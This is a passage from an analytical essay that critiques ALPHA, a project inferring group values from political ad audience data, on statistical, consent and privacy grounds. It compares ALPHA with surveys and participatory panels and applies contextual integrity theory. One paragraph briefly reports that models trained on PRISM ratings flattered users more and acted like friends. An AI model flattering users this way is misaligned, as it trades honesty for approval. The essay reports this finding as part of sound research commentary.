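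The preprint's formula for similarity in ads cannot have produced its published results. It is a standard formula for rank correlation,

1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between two states' ranks for an ad and n is the number of ads. The formula works only if the ranks run from 1 to n, but here they run from 1 to about 50, while n is about 1.5 million. The fraction is then so small that every pair of states scores almost exactly 1. The preprint's chart includes values below zero, so the team must have calculated something else. A reviewer would need the code to know what the correlations measure.

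Even with better data, the method would show only whether regions that receive similar ads hold similar opinions, not which ads go with which opinions. Suppose that campaigners for renewable energy advertise mainly to skeptics, to change their minds. Skeptical regions would receive similar ads and hold similar opinions, so the correlation would be high. But anyone who took ad delivery as a sign of support would get every region's opinion backward. This could easily happen with ads on social issues, because many of them aim to persuade.

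The models' survey scores are also inconclusive. In the AAAI paper, the topics of the ads and of the OpinionQA-XL survey questions overlap by only 28.25%, yet the 13-billion-parameter model scores above 91 in eight varied categories, including religion and online dating. Bhattacharyya and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned something general about people, but more evenly spread answers could also have raised its scores. If the ads did teach the model about opinions, the gains should be larger on topics that the ads cover, which a reviewer could ask the team to check.

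### From a group's average to its members

The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a pattern across groups also holds for the people in them. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic demonstration in 1950 with US census data. States with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, but immigrants were less literate on average than people born in the country. They had tended to settle in states where literacy was already high.

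The same thing can happen with ads. Suppose two states have 100 people each, and an ad for renewable energy runs in both.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the ad and support renewable energy | 30 | 10 |
| Saw the ad and do not support it | 30 | 30 |
| Did not see the ad and support it | 30 | 30 |
| Did not see the ad and do not support it | 10 | 30 |

The ad reached 60 people in State A and 40 in State B. Support for renewable energy is also 60% in State A and 40% in State B, so delivery appears to follow opinion. But an analyst with only the state totals could not discover that, within each state, people who saw the ad were less likely to support renewable energy than those who did not (50% against 75% in State A, and 25% against 50% in State B).

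A researcher who wants only each state's average opinion commits no fallacy by comparing states, although the comparison could still fail for the reasons above. The fallacy is using the result to describe a person. ALPHA's steerability test prompts the model to answer as "a person" with a given trait, and a chatbot user may ask for the view of a 30-year-old woman in Ohio. Even if the average is correct, a model that answers yes for a group in which 60% would say yes is wrong about the other 40%.

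### Predicting clicks accurately

Some behavioral data are much stronger evidence than ad delivery data. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) used tests that the news site Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. Upworthy randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article and recorded their clicks. Because the headlines were assigned at random, and not by a platform's predictions about readers, a clear difference in clicks must come mainly from the wording.

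Jung and An asked a language model with 8 billion parameters which of two headlines readers would click more. It was right on 53.7% of 2,892 pairs, barely better than guessing. After they trained it on clicks from earlier tests, it was right on 86.5%. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model without this training, scored 72.1%. The untrained small model tended to pick headlines phrased as questions, which got fewer clicks.

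This is good evidence that behavioral records contain information a model otherwise lacks. The test pairs were relatively easy, since each came from a headline test with a clear winner. When the trained model had to pick the best of all the headlines for an article, usually about four, it succeeded 46% of the time.

We can learn little about values from this result. Both headlines in a pair lead to the same article, so a reader's interest in its subject cannot explain why one did better. The model learned which wording attracts clicks. The data also contain no information about the readers, so we cannot use them to determine what any group prefers or why. Typically about 1% of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, and the model's accuracy measures how well it predicts which headline this small minority clicked more often. Jung and An note that readers may dislike click-bait and still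 click it.

The study also did not compare people's behavior with their own stated views. The 53.7% figure measures a model's guesses, so it is not evidence that surveys of people would do badly.

The benefit of training on behavior also depended on which behavior the model predicted. In the same study, training improved predictions of likes on short videos by 20 percentage points. For news clicks, it did no better than asking a model that had seen the reader's history. No text-only method predicted how long people would watch a video much better than chance. A project that claims to learn from "behavior" in general therefore needs evidence for each kind, because success with likes does not show that a method works for viewing time.

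### What people click and what they endorse

People often click on things they would not choose on reflection. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested this in an audit of Twitter published in 2025. The site's ranking algorithm selected posts largely by predicting engagement, such as likes and replies. The researchers asked users about these posts and about the posts they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm showed users more posts expressing anger or hostility toward political opponents than the chronological feed did. Users did not prefer the political posts it selected, and these posts made them feel worse about the other side.

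A model trained on that engagement could learn that a group values hostility even though its members say they want less of it. Stated preferences have a weakness too. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by what users said they wanted, hostile content declined, but users might also have seen fewer posts from people they disagreed with. An assessor can still regard a large gap between engagement and stated preferences as a reason not to treat engagement as a value.

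Even a deliberate preference does not identify the value behind it. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in standard values questionnaires. They also chose realistic situations that mattered in their culture, such as family conflicts, and stated which values should take priority and how an AI system should respond.

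People with different priorities may give similar responses. Two people might both advise a daughter to take a job near her parents, one out of duty to family and the other because the job is secure. The advice alone doesn't show which value a model should apply when the secure job is far away. Yao and colleagues also point out that when people prefer one answer from an AI system to another, they may be responding to its accuracy or fluency. They recommend asking people directly about their priorities.

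Their results are also a problem for general surveys, because answers to the abstract questionnaires only weakly predicted what people would put first in a particular situation, and priorities could reverse from one topic to another. A project could therefore match a group's survey answers and still misjudge what its members want in practice. The study covers four Asian cultures. The researchers deliberately chose questions on which different values could lead to different answers, so ordinary requests to a chatbot may be less ambiguous.

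### Tests to require before accepting an inference

A reviewer can ask for the following evidence before anyone trains a model on inferred values.

1. The team should state in advance which value it expects to find in which group, and what result would prove it wrong. Otherwise almost any pattern in millions of records can look like a value.
2. It should have data on how people reacted, such as clicks per impression, preferably from ads or posts that a platform showed at random. If it has only delivery data, it should at least obtain the advertisers' targeting choices and remove ads aimed at particular groups. The platform's predictions would still affect the rest.
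3. It should run the control that ALPHA's main results lack: a second model trained on the same content with the audience labels shuffled.
4. It should predict each group's answers to specific questions and do better than a model that gives every group the national average. This baseline is harder to beat than it sounds. If 55% of men and 60% of women say yes to a question, predicting 57.5% for both scores 97.5 out of 100 on ALPHA's measure without any knowledge of how men and women differ.
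5. Any correlation between groups should come with the number of groups, the code and a permutation test. Fifty states allow a much stronger test than four regions, provided that the survey has enough respondents in each state.
6. The inference should hold up on a second platform and under different advertising goals. A supposed value that changes when an advertiser asks for purchases instead of clicks is probably a product of the ad system.
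7. Volunteers should let the team compare their records with their own answers and reasons. The team should report errors separately for each group and for members who disagree with the group's majority. This is the only test on the list that can detect the pattern in the two-state example.

ALPHA's published results do not meet the second, third or seventh of these requirements, so they do not show what any of the groups values.

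## Comparing the method with asking people directly

Even if a project met all those requirements and its records showed what a group values, the developer would still need a reason to infer those values from records when the people concerned could state them. Using people's data without consent is harder to defend if willing participants could supply the same information. This test of necessity has long been part of research ethics. In the United States, for example, an ethics board may waive consent for a federally funded study only if the researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver. A method that is slower or more expensive may still be practicable.

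The result of the test depends on what the developer wants to know. A developer predicting which headline readers will click may need click records, because readers may not know this about themselves. But people can say which values they want an AI system to follow, and often why. A developer who infers those values from ads has to show that asking people does not work.

### Skewed panels, falling response and cost

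The usual objection to asking people directly is that the people who answer are unrepresentative. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that the language models of the time, after training on human ratings, tended to express the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthy Americans. Those models are obsolete, but later work confirms that the choice of raters matters. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had 1,500 people talk to 21 AI models and rate the answers. They then simulated small panels that each chose one model for everyone. Panels of 100 American men tended to choose models that suited the US public less well than those chosen by representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white Americans chose models that suited the public well on average but left non-white people worse off.

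A developer can respond by recruiting a better panel or, without recruiting anyone, by handling the ratings differently. Ali and colleagues found that models trained on ratings from liberal, white or female raters scored 3 to 5 percentage points better on emotional awareness or toxicity than models trained on ratings from conservative, Black or male raters. How disagreement between raters was handled had a larger effect, as training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's rating alone.

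Falling survey response is a more serious problem, though the usual figures exaggerate it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite a fall in Pew's rate from 43% to below 4%, but the two figures measure different things. The 43% is the share of people Pew reached by telephone in 1997 who agreed to an interview. Pew's response rate that year, which also counts people it could not reach, was 36%. The recent figure matches the cumulative rate for Pew's online panel, which counts everyone who declined to join or later left. Roughly nine in ten current members answer a typical survey.

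A low response rate distorts a survey only if the people who stay silent differ from those who answer:

error = share who do not answer × (average of those who answer − average of those who do not).

Suppose 4% of the people contacted for a poll answer, and 62% of them support a policy. If 60% of those who don't answer also support it, the error is 0.96 × 2, or about 2 points. If only 40% do, the error is about 21 points. Pollsters weight the answers to match the census, which removes the part of the difference that traits such as age and education explain, but not the rest. Pew has found, for instance, that people who answer its polls do much more volunteer work than the general public.

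ALPHA's researchers graded their models against Pew's surveys, so they are badly placed to object that surveys are too unreliable to show what Americans think. If that were true, ALPHA's scores would mean little. A developer who considers the surveys reliable enough to grade a model could train on them instead, as Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) did in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*.

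Asking people directly costs little by the standards of AI companies. Kirk and colleagues paid participants £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or £10.50 each and about £15,750 for all 1,500, before platform fees and staff time. A company could repeat this every month for less than £200,000 a year in participants' pay. Using behavioral data also costs money, since ALPHA's team needed 32 high-end processors to train on its 50 million examples.

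### What developers and researchers have learned by asking

The participants in PRISM, the dataset Kirk and colleagues collected, gave informed consent and were born in 75 countries. Before rating anything, they described their own values and wrote instructions for how an AI system should behave. Each then held up to six conversations with AI models on subjects they chose, including some about values and issues that divide their communities, and explained what was good or bad about each conversation. The best-liked model was people's first choice only 45% of the time, so no single model would satisfy most of them.

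The researchers asked participants how important it was that a model be aligned with their values. The average answer was 54 out of 100, and answers varied widely in both directions. Many people may not want what pluralistic alignment offers, and nobody could have learned this from a record of the ads those people saw.

For Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans proposed statements about how an AI system should behave and voted on each other's. Anthropic trained a model on the statements with broad support. The model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own rules and performed equally well in language and mathematics. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that many of the statements, such as "The AI should be fun,"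 were too vague to guide a model.

Researchers tried to get more specific answers from a representative sample of 500 Americans. Each participant considered a difficult request, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. A chatbot interviewed the participant about what to pay attention to in order to reply well, and wrote the result on a card. One card was about whether the reply helps the girl find people with more life experience. Participants then saw pairs of cards and judged which value was wiser in that situation. These judgments form a network called the moral graph, in which the values participants consider wisest rank highest.

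In the trial, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value did not win. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked at the top, although nobody had labeled the women as experts. These are good results for a process that deals with divisive subjects, but the trial covered only three requests, and the researchers left training a model on the graph for later work.

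In its 2025 survey, OpenAI showed participants in 19 countries between 5 and 20 requests, each with four possible answers. Participants ranked the answers and explained their choices, in their native language if they wished. When a model applied OpenAI's written rules to the same answers, its results matched the participants' judgments about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals and rejected or postponed others. It did not check with the participants that the proposals matched what they meant.

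*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same study, recorded people's reasons and released about 15,000 criteria that participants rated or wrote for 986 requests. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion required the model to avoid religious commentary and another required it to include the Islamic context. A developer can see that conflict and decide what to do about it. In a test with 982 raters, raters preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time. That is better than chance but leaves much of each person's preference unexplained.

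The 1,095 Americans and Germans in Ali and colleagues' study knew that their ratings would help train future models. Each rated five answers on five scales, such as toxicity and helpfulness. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. But people within each group disagreed a lot, and raters gave different scores to the same answer in 85% of cases. Averaging a group's responses hides most of this disagreement, whether the data come from ratings or from ads.

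### Breadth, freshness and time to think

ALPHA's audience is far larger than any of these panels, but a developer who needs the views of tens of thousands of people can ask for them instead of inferring them. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) includes data from an online consultation in 22 languages, in which 54,000 people cast 892,000 votes on policy proposals. The participants chose to take part, so they do not represent Europeans in general.

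Behavioral records arrive every day, while a panel takes time to recruit and survey. PRISM took one month to collect its data. However, new records don't affect a model until someone retrains it, and ALPHA's ads stop in early 2024. Some preferences also change slowly. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited PRISM's participants back after two years, and 530 returned. Although most now used AI much more often, 92% agreed that the instructions they had written in 2023 still reflected their preferences. Seeing their old words may have encouraged them to agree, and opinions on a current political dispute could shift faster.

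The returning participants talked to four models at once, so the researchers could compare their behavior with their stated preferences. The model a participant rated highest was also the one they would pay the most for 72% of the time. Behavior was a weak guide to preference, even in a conversation with the models themselves. Signals such as which model a participant wrote to first, or how much they wrote, matched the stated favorite only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

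Quick ratings have a related weakness. Models that Kirk and colleagues trained on PRISM's ratings flattered users more and acted more like friends, and participants rewarded both behaviors. Someone comparing four answers in a few minutes has little time to consider whether flattery is good for her. The moral graph gives people more opportunity to reflect, and participants said it left them with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. Its questions are also about particular situations rather than abstract values. When values are inferred from behavior such as scrolling past an ad, people have no occasion to reflect on them.

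People also seem to prefer being asked. Participants in the 2026 study rated ways of tailoring a model to them. Methods that use their stated preferences or ratings averaged 74.2 out of 100, while methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history averaged 52.5. These people had volunteered for research twice, and the question concerned personal models rather than models of groups, so the gap among the general public could differ.

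### People who never answer and people who are never recorded

The best argument for behavioral data is that it includes people who never answer surveys. A man who throws away every invitation from Pew may use Facebook daily, and the ads he sees count toward the totals for his age group and state. But those totals do not separate him from neighbors who do answer surveys, so ALPHA's models cannot learn how his views differ from theirs. People may also not answer because they are busy or were never invited, but if someone has decided to keep his opinions to himself, a developer who infers them anyway overrides that decision.

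Platforms and surveys leave out different people. Roughly three in ten American adults do not use Facebook, according to Pew. ALPHA also covers only ads in English, so it omits Spanish-language campaigns and the audiences they reached. People with no account and no interest in surveys appear in neither source, and only a door-to-door interviewer is likely to reach them.

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used the Integrated Values Survey, which draws on interviews, mostly face to face, with 156,658 people in 92 countries. They had language models turn the answers of 2,000 respondents into realistic requests, each with one reply that fitted the respondent's values and one that did not. They then trained a separate small model for each of five countries. Training reduced the models' error, measured against an independent study of national cultures, by between 15.7% for Japan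 and 27.7% for India. The method is still crude, because the trained models kept only about 18% of the variation between countries.

The team could not recruit enough people in Malaysia or Zimbabwe to judge the results through Prolific, an online panel that many researchers use, though the survey's interviewers had reached both countries. Wein (2026), in *Good evidence as a starting point for more democratic technology*, argues that research on the values of AI systems should start with the least connected people. Research that relies on ad records or online panels cannot start with them.

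### How large a gain would justify dispensing with consent

Most of ALPHA's models gained one or two points on representativeness over the models they started from, and the 13-billion-parameter model gained 4.6. The test of necessity requires a different comparison, because it concerns how much the records add to what willing participants can provide. A rough standard comes from Suh and colleagues, who trained models on Pew's published answers to 3,229 questions, broken down by 22 groups such as Republicans or college graduates, and tested them on surveys left out of the training.

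They measure the distance between a model's answers and a group's in the same way ALPHA does for steerability, apparently on the same scale. The results below are for the smallest Llama 2 model, converted to scores out of 100.

| Training data | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Ads and their audiences (ALPHA) | 79.2 | 82.0 |
| Survey answers (Suh and colleagues) | 82.7 | 89.4 |

Training on survey answers improved the model more than twice as much as ALPHA's training did. In Suh and colleagues' test, a model that gave every answer equal probability would score 82.2, about the same as ALPHA's model after training. The comparison is approximate because the two teams started from different versions of the model and may have used different questions. The survey-trained model also had the advantage of learning from the same pollster's earlier questions, but it improved by a similar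 amount on the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs.

Suh and colleagues also checked whether their model used the group's name in the prompt. The model came closer to a group's real answers when the prompt named that group than when it named a very different one. The original model did not reliably show this difference. ALPHA's published results do not include such a check.

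Pew's respondents agreed to answer a survey, not to train an AI system, so this too is a secondary use. But they chose to state their opinions and knew that Pew would publish the totals. Anyone who considers even this use improper can pay new participants who know the purpose, as Ali and colleagues did.

A gain of one or two points is also small next to the effect of ordinary technical choices. Changing only the wording of the instruction moved the score of Suh and colleagues' original model by 2.2 points. To justify using behavioral data without consent, the data would have to improve a model already trained on surveys or ratings by clearly more than that. The gain should also appear among people whom surveys miss, because representing them is the reason for using the records. An extra ten points for such a group, on questions that affect how a service treats its members, would be a serious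 argument for using the records without consent.

These thresholds are matters of judgment, and no formula can determine permission from a benchmark score. It is also hard in practice to show that a model represents people who do not answer surveys, because the developer needs to know what those people think and must therefore persuade at least some of them to answer. The developer can then train on those answers.

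### Using records to decide whom to ask

Records can still help a developer ask better questions. One design would use aggregate data only to find gaps in the surveys, such as a region where ads on a subject reach an unusual audience but few people have been surveyed. The developer would then recruit people there, ask them about the subject, and train the model only on their answers. If the unusual audience was a product of the platform's predictions, the mistake would waste some interviews but would not end up in the model. Suh and colleagues suggest that their own models could similarly help pollsters choose which groups to sample more heavily, but would not replace the people in those groups.

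A developer could also ask volunteers for both their records and their opinions. PRISM's returning participants agreed to let researchers link their new answers to their old ones, and a developer could seek the same kind of permission for viewing or purchase histories. This would show where the volunteers' behavior differs from their stated values, and they could explain why.

The developer should not define the gaps only by age, gender and state. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) used a person's earlier ratings to write a short description of that person's values. In four of five datasets, two of them small, these descriptions predicted the person's other ratings better than demographic details did. The exception was a set of Pew questions for which political affiliation was highly predictive, and ALPHA's records don't include political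 affiliation. Asking each volunteer a few questions may therefore reveal more about who is missing than sorting millions of ad records by age and state.

At PRISM's rate of pay, paying 200 participants in each of 20 neglected groups would cost £42,000. Finding them could cost much more, especially if interviewers had to go from door to door. A developer who claims that asking is impracticable should publish an estimate of that cost and the results of a pilot.

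## Checking each transfer of data against the norms of its setting

Even if surveys would not work, it may still be unacceptable for a developer to use the records. ALPHA's data passed from Facebook users to Meta, then to a public library, a research lab and finally a model. The users had no reason to expect that it would end up there. An assessor can examine each transfer using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has developed since 2004.

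### Five parameters and four steps

Under contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether information moves appropriately, whereas privacy rules are often based on whether the information is private or public, or whether someone consented to share it. A patient loses no privacy by telling her doctor about an illness, even though the information is sensitive, but she does lose privacy if the doctor tells her employer.

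Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes every flow of information with five parameters: the subject (the person it is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which it moves, such as consent, confidentiality or a judge's warrant). People are identified by role, such as doctor or customer, because norms attach to roles. Changing one parameter can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. For example, passersby on a street can normally see who is looking at them. A street camera removes this reciprocity, which was part of the transmission principle, so the flow changes even if, as the camera's defenders may say, anyone could see the passersby anyway.

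The norms belong to a social setting, or context, such as health care, education or politics, and support its purposes. For example, patients who expect their doctors to disclose their medical information may lie to them or stay away, which endangers other people's health as well as their own.

*Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) divides the analysis into four steps. The assessor describes the flow, identifies the setting's established norms, checks whether the flow departs from them, and then judges whether any departure is legitimate. That judgment covers who gains and who loses, the effects on values such as fairness and democracy, and whether the new flow helps or hinders the purposes of the setting. A departure counts against a new practice, but the practice may still be legitimate. For example, laws that require doctors to report certain infections to health officials override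 confidentiality, and some patients would prefer that they didn't. The reporting is still legitimate because stopping the spread of disease is one of the purposes of health care.

### ALPHA's chain of transfers

The table applies the five parameters to ALPHA. Its last column assumes that a company offers the finished model to the public.

| | User to Meta | Meta to public library | Library to research lab | Lab to model | Model to its users |
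|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The Facebook or Instagram user | The advertiser, and the groups it reached | The groups in the audience | The same groups | Anyone in a group that a prompt names |
| Sender | The user, through an app or browser | Meta | Meta, through the library | The researchers | The company offering the model |
| Recipient | Meta, as a platform that sells advertising | Anyone | Researchers at Adobe and two universities | The model's developer, here the same team | Anyone who asks, from a student to a campaign |
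| Type of information | Age, gender, location and activity | The ad, its cost and its audience by group | The same figures, in bulk | Rankings of each group's supposed interest | A group's supposed opinions and tastes |
| Transmission principle | Acceptance of Meta's terms | Publication, so that outsiders can inspect political ads | Meta's terms, which allow downloads of ads for analysis | The researchers' own decision | The company's usage policy, if it has one |
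| Likely norm | Meta may use the data to run its service and sell ads | The public may learn who paid for a political ad and whom it reached | Researchers may study political advertising | None settled | People who report a group's opinion explain how they know it |
| Where the norm may fail | Few users understand the terms, and some were aged 13 to 17 | Users had no say in the publication of figures about their group | The team studies the audience instead of the advertiser | The groups cannot inspect, correct or withdraw the rankings | The answer has no source or margin of error |

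The first transfer relies on users' acceptance of Meta's terms. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argues that clearer privacy policies cannot fix such agreements, because nobody can understand all the relevant facts when they agree. She wants norms for each setting that limit what websites may collect and pass on.

The percentages describe a different subject when they move from the library to the lab. In the library, they are mainly information about an advertiser and may show, for instance, that its campaign reached mostly older men in Ohio. Bhattacharyya and colleagues treat them as information about older men in Ohio. A reviewer who asked only whether the data were public would miss this change.

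The step from lab to model is awkward for the theory because it need not involve a transfer of data. The researchers already have the audience figures and start using them differently. Nissenbaum reports that the computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged her to add use as a sixth parameter, and that she is increasingly persuaded, because one company can buy another and so obtain data that the two could not have shared while separate. ALPHA provides another reason to add it, since without a parameter for use the theory hardly accounts for the step that turns audience figures into training examples.

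### Open data or a tool for accountability

Whether taking figures from the library breaks a norm depends on why the library exists. Meta may have published the figures for anyone to use. The library is open to the public, Meta invited experts to look for trends in it, and the figures don't identify anyone. People use census tables for purposes that the census takers never considered, such as deciding where to open a shop, and hardly anyone objects. If the library resembles a census table, the researchers broke no norm by taking figures from it. Research would also suffer if everyone who used public statistics first had to find out what the publisher intended.

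Alternatively, Meta may have published the figures so that the public could hold advertisers to account. The library's contents support this reading, since the only US ads with audience figures are those on social issues, elections or politics. If Meta had wanted to supply general statistics about audiences, it would have included figures for ads for ordinary products. On this reading, the library informs the public about organizations trying to influence it. ALPHA reverses this flow of information by using data about the public to train models that write ads.

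Other studies have used the library to examine advertisers and the platform, which fits its accountability purpose. *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs* (2025) used language models to sort 8,047 US election ads from October 2024 by topic, so ALPHA is not unusual in applying AI to the library. The study called the audience figures "delivery patterns" and did not present them as evidence of whom advertisers had targeted. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) examined how political ads reached men and women, and used Meta's separate targeting data to account for advertisers' choices.

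The accountability reading explains the library's contents better, and on that reading ALPHA departs from the norm. The departure could still be legitimate. Its beneficiaries would include the researchers, companies that want such models and, if the method worked, groups that paid raters fail to represent. Those it could harm include groups that the model describes inaccurately and voters who receive more persuasive political ads.

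Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their consent. Nissenbaum argues that people were also angry about who had received the data and about the aim of manipulating voters, and she counts the damage to democratic government as part of the violation. ALPHA is a much milder case, since it involves researchers using group percentages, not a campaign using personal profiles. But its project page offers the data for writing ads and selecting audiences, and a campaign could use them for both. Data from a library meant for checking on political advertisers would then help those advertisers, and Meta would have an excuse to publish less.

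A lab that trains a model only to test whether audience data predict opinions has a good defense under either reading, but releasing the data for general use in advertising is hard to defend under the accountability reading. Even if the library is open to every use, the last two transfers still need a justification, because permission to read a statistic about a group does not obviously include permission to build a model meant to represent that group's views.

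### Inferences and group figures

All of this assumes that contextual integrity applies to ALPHA's data. Nissenbaum defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, but the percentage of an ad's audience who were women aged 25 to 34 is not a fact about any particular woman. In *What's Privacy Good for?*, Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025) object more broadly that contextual integrity covers only meaningful facts, such as a person's age, and leaves out raw traces of behavior and anything that software infers from other data. They conclude that it cannot judge the many AI services that rely on inference. They would define privacy as protection from the harms of data use, however someone obtained the data.

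They are right about raw traces, which Nissenbaum herself calls "data primitives" and considers a serious problem for her theory. A computer registers a mouse click as an electrical pulse. Nobody has norms about pulses, only about what they turn out to mean, such as an order for shoes or a search for information on syphilis. So engineers cannot use existing norms to decide whether a motion sensor should store its readings.

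The theory does cover inferences. Nissenbaum compares data to a food chain, in which analysts derive higher-order facts from lower-order ones. In a well-known case, the American retailer Target analyzed purchases to identify pregnant customers. Nissenbaum argues that an assessor must judge the flow of an inferred fact separately, since the logic of an inference has no bearing on whether anyone should make it. She therefore does not adopt, as a general rule, the assumption companies tend to make, that if they may hold shopping records, they may also hold whatever they can work out from them. Nor does she adopt the opposite rule, which common sense suggests, that the stricter norms for pregnancy should extend to the vitamin and toiletry purchases that reveal it.

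She uses fertilizer as an analogy. A fertilizer bomb is not acceptable just because people are allowed to buy its ingredients, and the danger of the bomb can justify registering people who buy large amounts of fertilizer. Similarly, an audience percentage may be harmless in a library but still need restrictions once a lab can use it to make a claim about what a group thinks of abortion.

Nissenbaum treats categories invented by an analyst like natural ones, because both single people out for different treatment. For example, data brokers use the label "rural everlasting" for older, less educated people of low net worth in the countryside. Although the brokers invented this class, people in it may see different ads or prices from everyone else. ALPHA's groups are more familiar, but the property it assigns to them, a rank for interest in an ad, is also the analyst's invention.

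Group figures are harder to fit into the theory because the middle of ALPHA's chain has no individual subject, although the end does. One way of moving up Nissenbaum's chain is to find a pattern in one group and apply it to people who are not in the data. A user applies such a pattern when he asks the model what his 30-year-old neighbor in Ohio is likely to believe. The answer is a claim about her, even though she may never have had a Facebook account, and the user may act on it.

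In *You Still See Me*, Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian (2024) warn that techniques for protecting individual records can fail to solve this problem, since broad patterns in a population may help a company target individuals. They contrast such uses with studies of wage gaps in Boston, which also relied on aggregate data. The institutions in those studies contributed wage figures for that specific purpose and knew in advance exactly which calculations the researchers would run. Facebook users did not contribute data to ALPHA in this way. Aggregation protected their identities in both the library and the training data, but gave them no say in what the figures were used for.

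An assessor who checks each transfer separately may also miss a problem with the chain as a whole. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) calls a privacy harm compositional if every step was lawful and necessary to the result, yet the whole chain broke the norms of the original setting and affected someone. In its example, a cancer survivor lives in a country where she does not have to tell insurers about her past illness. She discusses her fears with a chatbot that remembers conversations, and later asks it to help with an insurance form. The chatbot's draft never mentions cancer but refers to regular hospital visits, and the insurer's software rates her a higher risk. Nobody has shown that ALPHA harmed anyone in this way, but its chain has the same structure. People gave Meta their age to open an account, and a stranger may eventually receive an answer about how people of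 that age vote. The assessor should therefore compare the end of the chain with the beginning, as well as each step with the one before.

Some claims are never linked to an individual, such as when a chart shows that a region dislikes immigrants. Contextual integrity is of little help with these claims, so an assessor needs an account of what groups are owed.

### If AI could infer everything from everything

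Better inference also threatens the theory, because if a model could deduce someone's religion from her shopping or her politics from her photographs, norms for different types of information would protect nothing. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) use the term "privacy nihilism" for the conclusion that regulators should therefore abandon categories such as health data.

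Part of Engelmann and Nissenbaum's reply is that many celebrated inferences are poor. They use the term "conceptual overfitting" for forcing a complex idea onto whatever data are available, and compare it to a drunkard looking for his keys under a streetlight because it is too dark where he dropped them. In one widely cited study, researchers paid online workers to fill in a depression questionnaire, sorted them into depressed and healthy groups, and trained a model to tell the groups apart by the colors of their Instagram photographs. Doctors diagnose depression from interviews, medical history and examinations, and use questionnaires only as support.

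They also describe proxy hopping, in which an analyst infers one thing and then uses it to infer another. In one study, researchers inferred from a phone's motion sensor that its owner was walking, and from the walking how she felt. Errors in the first inference carry over into the second. ALPHA makes two such hops, from the ads a group received to its interests, and from its interests to its opinions.

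This argument will weaken wherever the inferences improve, as Jung and An's predictions of clicks did with training. If a future project accurately inferred a group's opinions from its behavior, the charge of conceptual overfitting would no longer hold, but the group might have more reason to object.

The rest of the reply applies even when the inferences are accurate. The type of information is only one of five parameters, so regulators can also restrict who receives it and on what conditions. US health privacy rules already do this by specifying which professionals may receive which records and what they may do with them. Engelmann and Nissenbaum add that calling data "publicly available", as OpenAI and the facial recognition company Clearview AI have done, is an incomplete defense because it leaves out the other parameters. A lab running a project like ALPHA could release the data only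 to researchers studying representation and forbid its use in political advertising, much as the ALPHA preprint promised.

### The pull of existing practice

Gajavalli and colleagues also object that a theory based on norms gives no grounds for condemning a practice once it has become normal. They argue that if everyone posts photographs online, contextual integrity provides no reason to object to posting them, even after new software can turn them into fake pornography.

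The theory does begin with a presumption in favor of established norms. Nissenbaum defends this by arguing that such norms usually represent a compromise among many interests. She acknowledges that critics may call this naive, since powerful people often decide what becomes normal, and she relies on the three-level evaluation to identify those cases. The photographs are a weak example, because making pornography from them is a new flow with a new type of information, which is easy to condemn under the theory.

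Meta's tracking of its users is a better example. Advertising has paid for social media for about twenty years, so an assessor who only looks for departures from custom will approve the first column of the table without further scrutiny. The remedy is to evaluate old practices too. In the 2019 article, Nissenbaum says that an assessor can judge a flow by its effects on interests, values and purposes without first finding an older practice for comparison.

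*The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique from legal scholarship, argues that the theory's complexity favors corporations in court because they have more money and experience than the individuals who sue them. A company can always argue about what the context was or which norm applied. An assessor can reduce this advantage by following Nissenbaum's principle that the burden of proof falls on whoever processes the data. The ALPHA team would then have to show that its use of the data was appropriate.

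### Measuring norms that nobody has written down

There may be no norm for the transfer of data from lab to model. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that some data flows have no governing norm, which leaves it indeterminate whether they are appropriate. Surveys can at least show what people expect.

Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, generated questions about data flows in education by combining values of the five parameters. They asked more than 450 people recruited online about 1,400 flows, such as a professor sharing a student's grade with a teaching assistant who must keep it confidential. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". The team turned flows that enough people approved into formal rules. Software could then check whether a new flow complied with the rules, and whether the rules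 together allowed something that participants had rejected.

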